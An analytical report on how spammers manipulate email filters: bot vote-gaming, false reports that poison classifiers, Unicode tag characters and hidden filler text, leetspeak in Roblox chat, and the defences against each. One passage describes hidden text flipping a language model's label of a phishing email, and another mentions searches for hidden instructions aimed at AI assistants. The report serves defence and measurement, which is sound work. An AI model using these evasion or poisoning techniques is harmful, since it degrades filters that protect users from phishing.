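Microsoft predicted in its blog post that few spammers would copy the method because it took so much manual work, but bots, programs that can operate many accounts at once, could do the voting instead. In *Spam or ham?*, Ramachandran, Dasgupta and colleagues (2011) studied four months of votes at a large webmail provider and found what they called vote gaming attacks, in which spammers used bots to vote "not spam" from accounts they had taken over. According to the paper, the false votes cause the filter to mislabel spam as legitimate, which lets the spammer keep sending from the same network addresses for longer.

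Ramachandran's dissertation from the same year, *Mitigating spam using network-level features* (2011), describes two other ways that spammers protected their addresses. They checked public blacklists to see which addresses were listed, and they sent spam from blocks of addresses they had hijacked.

Ramachandran and colleagues concluded that existing detectors could not find the accounts involved in vote gaming, probably partly because those detectors looked for other behaviour. In *BotGraph*, for example, Zhao, Xie and colleagues used records of sign-ups, logins and sent mail to find Hotmail accounts that bots had created. Such records may be of little help in finding a hijacked account that only votes, because a real person opened it, perhaps years earlier, and it may never send spam.

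The 2011 study instead used clustering, which groups accounts that behave alike and can expose accounts that look harmless individually. Suppose each honest user casts five "not spam" votes, spread at random over 100,000 senders. Only about one pair of these users in 4,000 would have voted for the same sender, and almost no pair would share three. Two accounts run by the same bot might share all five. In practice, many honest users vote for the same popular newsletters, so a detector has to give more weight to shared votes for obscure senders.

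The method flagged 1.1 million accounts as potentially compromised, with a false positive rate of 0.17 percent. Ramachandran and colleagues report that it was nearly ten times as effective as clustering methods designed to catch bots that send spam. If the false positive rate is the share of honest accounts flagged by mistake, the method would wrongly flag 170,000 of every 100 million honest accounts. That might be acceptable if the service ignored those accounts' votes, but not if it closed the accounts.

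This is stronger evidence than the Hotmail complaint because it comes from the votes themselves, and it suggests that the practice was common by 2011. But the number of suspicious accounts is not enough to determine the effect on the filter, which in the simple linear model depends on what share of the votes on similar messages were false. The study's headline figures include neither that share nor the amount of extra spam that reached inboxes.

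### Attempts to skew Gmail's classifier

*Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018) reports that some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly tried to mislead Gmail's filter by reporting huge amounts of spam as "not spam". There were at least four large attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018. Hearn wrote in 2014 that Gmail seemed to have won the war on spam, at least for the time being, but some groups evidently still thought it was worth attacking.

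Bursztein, who later led the work on RETVec, does not report how many accounts took part, how much the false reports changed the classifier or how much spam got through. The spammers may have kept trying because earlier attempts had worked or because none had worked yet. The count also excludes any attempts Google didn't notice.

By then Gmail's filtering layers included a deep-learning classifier, a large linear classifier and the reputation system. False votes could affect several of these at once, since they might all learn from the same reports, but a spammer would still have to get past all of them.

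### False "spam" reports against legitimate senders

An attacker could also use the same buttons to harm a legitimate sender, for example by subscribing many accounts to a competitor's newsletter and reporting every issue as spam. The attack is harder to use against private correspondence, because the attacker's accounts have to receive a message before they can report it.

Bursztein calls this abuse "feedback weaponization" and lists competition, revenge and covering one's tracks among the motives. The examples come from outside email, however. In 2017 users of the message board 4chan left thousands of one-star ratings for the CNN app, and a post on a black-market forum discussed how to "use Google" to take out a competitor. Hearn writes that Google saw false reports from competitors in its advertising service, and that they would be a risk for email if services could no longer read messages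 to check users' reports. These sources show that attackers had the motive and the means, but they don't show how often false reports got legitimate mail blocked.

An attacker might be able to damage a website's reputation without false reports. Word to the Wise's *Marking mail as spam says what?* (2018) describes an unwanted email whose only link pointed to the recipient's own website, and discusses whether reporting it to Google would damage the website's reputation, without reaching a definite answer. In the system Hearn describes, a link can get a bad reputation from the address that sends it, so some damage is possible. A company whose links appear in a lot of legitimate mail would probably be safe, but a small one might not be.

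An attacker could therefore send blatant spam containing a competitor's link and wait for honest users to report it. This would be a focused attack on a link instead of on words. Bursztein warns against assuming that the owner of promoted content is behind the abuse, because attackers have often boosted other people's content to cover their tracks or to get innocent users punished. Bursztein also advises services never to penalise anyone based on reports alone, but to check first that the reports are genuine and then combine them with other evidence.

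### Limits on each account's influence

Bursztein recommends three safeguards against false "not spam" votes. The first is to prevent a small group of users or network addresses from supplying a large part of the training data. A service can cap the number of examples it accepts from each user, or give less weight to each additional report from the same user.

Suppose 20,000 honest users each send one report about messages with similar wording. The table shows the share of total weight an attacker would have under different rules.

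| Attack | No limit | At most five reports per account | Each further report counts half as much as the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 accounts, 100 reports each | 83% | 20% | 9% |
| 100,000 accounts, one report each | 83% | 83% | 83% |

Both rules work well against a few accounts that each send many reports, but have no effect when an attacker spreads the reports thinly across many accounts. The attacker in the second row does have to buy a hundred times as many accounts, though. By Hearn's figures, Gmail accounts cost roughly $100 per thousand in 2014, up from about $25 before Google improved its checks on new accounts. At $100 per thousand, the 1,000 accounts would cost $100 and the 100,000 would cost $10,000. Hotmail accounts were about a tenth of the price. Hearn thought it would be hard to push the price much higher, because attackers could buy SIM cards in bulk to pass phone checks.

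Capping the influence of each network address would also hamper an attacker who runs many accounts from a few machines, but it would do less against a botnet, a network of hijacked computers with different addresses. Bursztein acknowledges that such restrictions encourage attackers to buy fake accounts and use hijacked computers.

Another option is to give more weight to users with a good record. Zheleva and colleagues designed such a system for "spam" reports. It gives near-identical messages the same signature, a short code that stays the same after small changes in the text, and then computes

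score(s) = Σ trust(u)

The sum runs over the trusted users u who have reported a message with signature s. When the score passes a threshold, the system treats all messages with that signature as spam. Users gain trust when their reports agree with those of other trusted users. The system rewards each user at most once in a given period, so nobody can become highly trusted too quickly.

Zheleva and colleagues used several months of real reports from a large email provider to test how well the system caught spam. They treated that data as free of malicious users and simulated attackers separately. In the simulations, they could keep the damage within reasonable limits unless the attacker controlled most of the provider's accounts.

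That condition may be less reassuring than it sounds, because many honest users never report anything. *BotGraph* found over 26 million bot-created accounts in two months of Hotmail records covering more than 500 million users, or about 5 percent. If all of them had voted, they would have outnumbered the honest voters unless more than about one in 18 honest users had also voted. These accounts belonged to botnets that sent spam, and there is no evidence that they voted.

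Hijacked accounts are a more serious problem for this design than new accounts, which have to earn trust. A stolen account may already have years of its owner's honest reports. Ramachandran and colleagues' clustering could help because it looks for accounts that vote together, regardless of how old or well-behaved they are.

### Tests before a new model goes into service

Bursztein's other two safeguards check the trained model rather than individual reports. One is to compare a new classifier with the previous version before relying on it. The service can run both on the same live mail, with only the old one deciding what to deliver, and compare their verdicts. If they ran on mail from different days, changes in the spam could be mistaken for changes in the classifier. If the new classifier suddenly accepts messages from a group of senders that the old one blocked, someone can check who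 reported those messages as "not spam."

An attacker could get around this by working slowly. If each weekly version of the filter accepts only slightly more of the attacker's spam than the last, no single comparison may look alarming, even though the changes add up over several months.

The remaining safeguard, which Bursztein calls a golden dataset, is a fixed collection of known attacks and normal messages that every new model must classify accurately before release. Because the collection stays the same, it can reveal gradual damage that comparisons between successive versions miss. It works somewhat like Reject On Negative Impact, but it tests a whole model instead of one training message.

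However, the collection can only reveal damage to the kinds of mail it contains. If an attacker has invented a new spelling and reported messages that use it as "not spam", no message in the collection will include that spelling. Kaspersky's usual quality checks had a similar limitation. The collection also needs new examples as spam changes, and the service has to choose them carefully, because examples taken from recent user reports could include the attacker's false labels.

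### The cost of learning more slowly

All these precautions can delay the response to new spam. Suppose one recipient in 200 reports a message, and the service blocks it after ten reports. If the service counts every report in full, it delivers about 2,000 copies before blocking the message. If it counts only reports from the quarter of reporters it trusts, it delivers about 8,000.

Spammers take advantage of delays in reputation scoring. According to Hearn, Gmail had to let mail from unknown sources through at first, because otherwise it could not find out whether users considered it spam. That gave spammers a reason to send as much as possible before the reputation scores caught up. Gmail's first reputation system calculated scores in batches and took hours to settle, so Google replaced it with one that updates continuously. Hearn thought even a three-minute delay would be too long.

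The comparison with an older version and the fixed test set suit classifiers that a service retrains periodically. A reputation system that changes by the minute has no finished model to test before release, so it has to rely mainly on limiting or weighting votes as they arrive. A service can use both systems, with reputation scores catching a new campaign while the slower classifier is being tested.

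Giving more weight to trusted users' reports does not always delay blocking. Zheleva and colleagues favored users who report spam early as well as accurately, so that a few of their reports could be enough to block a campaign. The security company Cloudmark built a commercial service on the same idea. It was meant to decide from the first few reports, and it filtered mail for about 180 million people. The delay would probably be longest for campaigns that reach few trusted users, such as those in a less common language.

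A service could instead be stricter only with "not spam" votes, the ones spammers need. It would still respond to new spam as quickly as before, but a legitimate sender blocked by mistake would have to wait longer to reach the inbox again. The filter already gets few corrections of such mistakes, and Hearn considered "not spam" reports just as important as "spam" reports.

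## Disguised text observed in recent email campaigns

In February 2026 a phishing campaign that offered loans to small businesses began inserting an invisible character inside words such as "funding". Microsoft (2026), which described the campaign in September, found it while searching for emails with hidden instructions to AI assistants. The sample its researchers examined contained split words but no such instructions.

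Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number, reserves the range U+E0000 to U+E007F for "tag" characters. These include copies of ordinary letters, digits and punctuation, but most programs display nothing for them. They were originally meant to mark the language of a text, though hardly anyone uses them for that now.

The spammers wrote "fun", then the tag version of a space (U+E0020), then "ding". An email program shows the seven letters side by side, so the recipient reads "funding". A keyword rule compares the stored characters one by one, so the match fails when the character after the "n" is U+E0020 instead of "d".

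A filter that learns can have the same problem. If it splits text only at white space, it stores the whole string as a new word, because Unicode doesn't class a tag space as white space. A filter that splits words into pieces might produce "fun", an unfamiliar fragment and "ding". Either filter would recover the original word if it first deleted invisible characters, which is Microsoft's main recommendation.

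Spammers have used other invisible characters in this way for years. Talos, Cisco's threat research group, found zero-width spaces between the letters of "Norton LifeLock" in a phishing email. Spammers use tag characters less often, so a filter that deletes zero-width spaces may not delete tag characters.

### The size of the campaign

Microsoft's search found about 21,000 messages with tag characters on 8 February and more than 1.3 million the next day, roughly 62 times as many. Comparing these two days could exaggerate the change, because 8 February was a Sunday and the campaign later almost stopped every weekend. But Microsoft puts the level for the whole preceding week, including weekdays, in the low thousands. That doesn't fit the figure of 21,000 very well, though the rise was abrupt by either figure.

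Little of this was legitimate mail. The first version of the search had picked up messages containing the flag emojis of England, Scotland and Wales, which include tag characters. After the researchers excluded these, about 96 percent of the remaining messages came from the campaign's finance-themed domains.

Microsoft dates the peak to both 11 February, with over 2.3 million messages, and 26 February, at the end of a range that reaches 2.37 million. TNW's *An AI hacking trick is now being used*, a news report on the findings, treats this as a contradiction. Both dates may be right, because the first comes from a chart that covers only about a week on either side of the campaign's start, and the second comes from a count that continues until June.

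The weekday volume had fallen by about 80 percent by late March, and it dropped sharply again after 15 May. The campaign continued without the tag characters. It had also started without them. According to TNW, the security company Fortra had already described the campaign in September 2025.

Besides splitting words, the spammers used 148 sender domains on 9 February. The busiest accounted for only 2.3 percent of the day's messages, so blocking any one domain would have stopped few of them. They sent the mail through ActiveCampaign, a legitimate marketing platform with a good reputation. ActiveCampaign told Microsoft that in its own tests, messages with invisible characters got the same verdicts as messages without them. The disguise may therefore have made no difference on that platform, but ActiveCampaign still relayed millions of these messages.

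### What the "over 99 percent" is a share of

According to Microsoft, more than 99 percent of the messages triggered defences that did not depend on detecting the tag characters, including sender and link reputation, authentication checks and machine-learning classifiers. This figure appears to cover only the campaign's messages with tag characters that passed through Defender for Office 365, Microsoft's email security service for organisations. It does not measure how much spam or phishing the service catches in general.

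A flagged message may still reach the inbox, and Microsoft doesn't report how many messages were delivered. On the busiest day, one percent would have been about 24,000 messages. Microsoft may have blocked some or all of those because of the search for tag characters.

Microsoft also doesn't break the figure down by type of defence. If sender reputation checks blocked nearly all the messages, the split words could have evaded the text classifier every time without getting them delivered. TNW's conclusion that the evasion failed seems right for the campaign's mail to Microsoft's customers, but the figures don't measure how well a text classifier would have done alone. The trick may also have worked better against other companies' filters.

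### Hidden stories in retail phishing

Other spammers leave the telltale words intact and surround them with innocent text that the recipient can't see. This is a good-word attack with the added words hidden. It also dates back to at least 2008, since *Exploring Content Concealment in Email* (2024) describes a system from that year that used text recognition and machine learning to detect it.

Barracuda's *Technique developed to evade traditional spam filters* (2026) reports more than a million phishing messages of this kind between April and mid-July 2026. The messages promised expiring rewards, points or gift cards. The average of about 10,000 a day is less than one percent of what Microsoft counted on 9 February. The two companies protect different mailboxes, so the comparison doesn't show which trick is more popular overall.

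The hidden text consisted of stories, everyday conversation and project notes. The senders included words such as "puppy", "rhythm" and "book" to outweigh "rewards", "expires" and "card". They combined several formatting instructions to hide the text. One cropped the visible area to nothing, another set the height of each line to zero, and a third moved the text about 10,000 pixels to the left. If an email program ignored one instruction, the others would still hide the text.

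Barracuda also found random text of size zero inside phrases, for example between "pass" and "word". This splits a word much as a tag character does.

Barracuda sells email filters, so it has an interest in making the threat look serious. It argues that language models make the technique easy because they can write a different story for every message. But it doesn't report how many of the million messages reached an inbox, or how often the hidden text changed a filter's classification.

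Independent evidence indicates that hidden text is common. Dalmiere and colleagues found hidden passages of meaningful text, such as news stories and Wikipedia articles, in 59 of their 386 phishing emails from 2024, or 15.3 percent. They also found long strings of hidden random characters in 15.1 percent, which may include some of the same emails. French users had reported all these messages, so the sample probably contains more mail that got past a filter than a vendor's list of detections would. The sample is small, however, and even if it were random, the margin of error on the 15.3 percent would be about 3.6 percentage points either way.

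The most common technique in that sample, found in 47 percent of the emails, was putting the main text in an image. This leaves a filter that reads only text with few words to count. Dalmiere and colleagues linked this technique to lower SpamAssassin scores, but they did not test the same messages with and without it.

*A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Modern Phishing Email Content* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2026) covers a much larger collection, 2.9 million phishing emails from June 2025 to June 2026, but gives less detail about hidden text. It describes invisible text as routine. Park, Lee and colleagues removed text hidden by two common settings so that they could study what victims see. The emails came through the Anti-Phishing Working Group, an industry coalition whose members include Microsoft, so the collection isn't fully independent of companies that sell filters.

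Cisco Talos tracked the use of hidden text in email from March 2024 to July 2025. It found hidden content far more often in spam than in legitimate mail, but published the comparison as a chart without counts. The comparison doesn't represent ordinary mail, because it used messages that customers had reclassified after disagreeing with the filter's verdict. The hidden content also included tracking images and layouts that legitimate senders hide on some screen sizes.

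Talos's individual examples are more useful because they show which parts of a filter hidden text can mislead. In one, hidden French words in an English phishing email confused Microsoft's language detection. A filter that chooses its rules by language could then apply the wrong ones. In another, the language model GPT-4o mini labelled a phishing email "Request Action" when it received the email's full source code. Adding a little hidden text changed the label to "Schedule Meeting".

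Talos states that inserting random characters between keywords significantly increases a campaign's success rate, but gives no figure. In the same article it calls the effect of hidden text on email defences "underexplored".

### Leetspeak in Roblox chat

Visible leetspeak hardly appears in these accounts of email, but people still use it to get past chat moderation. For *An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox*, Kaushik and Hasan (2026) recorded about 2 million messages in four games on Roblox, a platform popular with children. Roblox replaces blocked text with hash signs, so the recordings show both where moderation blocked text and what it let through.

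After the system had masked one player's entire message, the player wrote "what's your" and then "n@me". Another player got "d8ing" through. The first example is weaker evidence, because the plain word "name" also stayed visible in other players' messages. Altered swear words are better evidence, because Roblox usually masked common swear words but sometimes left versions with a digit or a dollar sign in place of letters visible.

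The study gives no success rate for leetspeak. Kaushik and Hasan looked for evasion in the messages of 94 players whom the system had already moderated several times. They also found signs that the system uses context as well as keywords, so literal matching may not explain every failure. They recommend adding pattern rules and approximate matching to catch altered spellings, and reserving language models for more serious cases such as grooming.

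The recordings date from 2024 and 2025. Roblox (2026) announced in March that its filter had begun sending uncertain cases to larger language models and was better at detecting leetspeak. It reported a 20-fold reduction in missed attempts to share or ask for personal information, but gave no separate figure for leetspeak.

### What each disguise does to a filter that learns

The three disguises affect a word-counting filter differently, both when the message arrives and after users report it.

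| Disguise | What the filter receives | What it learns from spam reports | What would undo the disguise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible substitution, as in "n@me" | A new word | The new spelling is a sign of spam | Working out the intended word |
| Invisible character inside a word | A new word or odd fragments | The new spelling is a sign of spam | Deleting invisible characters |
| Hidden filler | The spam words and many innocent ones | The innocent words are more likely to be spam | Reading only the visible text |

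Microsoft's example used only one kind of invisible character, the tag space. "Funding" has six gaps between its letters, so there are only 63 ways to put a tag space in one or more of them. A shared filter that updates after every report could learn all 63 quickly. If the spammers had used any of the 95 tag copies of printable characters in those gaps, there would have been about 780 billion possible spellings.

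Instead of learning each of those spellings separately, a filter can record whether a message contains any tag characters outside flag emojis. These characters are so rare in legitimate mail that their presence becomes strong evidence of spam after a few reports, even if the filter has never seen a particular word split before. This would not work for leetspeak, because digits and symbols are common in legitimate mail.

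Hidden filler can cause users' spam reports to poison the filter. If users report 101 phishing messages with "rhythm" in their hidden text, and the filter counts that text, the word's spam score rises as much as it would in a dictionary attack of 101 messages. The word could then count against a music teacher's legitimate email, even though the spammer only wanted to get the phishing messages delivered.

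None of these campaign reports measures this effect. A filter that trains only on visible text would avoid the problem, but it would have to determine what is visible as accurately as an email program does. Barracuda's examples hide the same text in several ways, which makes that harder.

### Messages that providers don't count

Barracuda's count of a million messages includes only those it detected. The count would be the same whether the campaign sent Barracuda's customers 1.1 million messages and Barracuda missed one in eleven, or sent 5 million and Barracuda missed four in five.

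Microsoft's count is less affected by this problem because the search looked for a fixed range of characters and could find a message whether or not the spam filter had caught it. The count is therefore probably close to complete for messages with tag characters in the mail that Microsoft searched. But the researchers noticed the campaign only because they were already looking for those characters, so they could have missed a similar campaign that used a different disguise. The drop after 15 May reflects the spammers' change of method and doesn't show that they sent less spam.

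A fairer test starts with mail that is known to be spam before any filter examines it. One source is Project Honey Pot, which collects messages sent to addresses that no real person uses. Răileanu and Luca (2026) used such mail in their *VBSpam email security comparative review*, whose public results cover ten full email security products and one open-source filter. Virus Bulletin (2026) reports that one of them, Bitdefender GravityZone Premium, caught 99.982 percent of spam and 99.940 percent of phishing without blocking any legitimate mail.

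These results come from outside the companies that make the filters, but half of the products took part privately and their results are unpublished, so the public results may be better than average. The overall catch rates combine disguised and ordinary spam, so they don't measure how much a disguise improves a message's chance of reaching the inbox.
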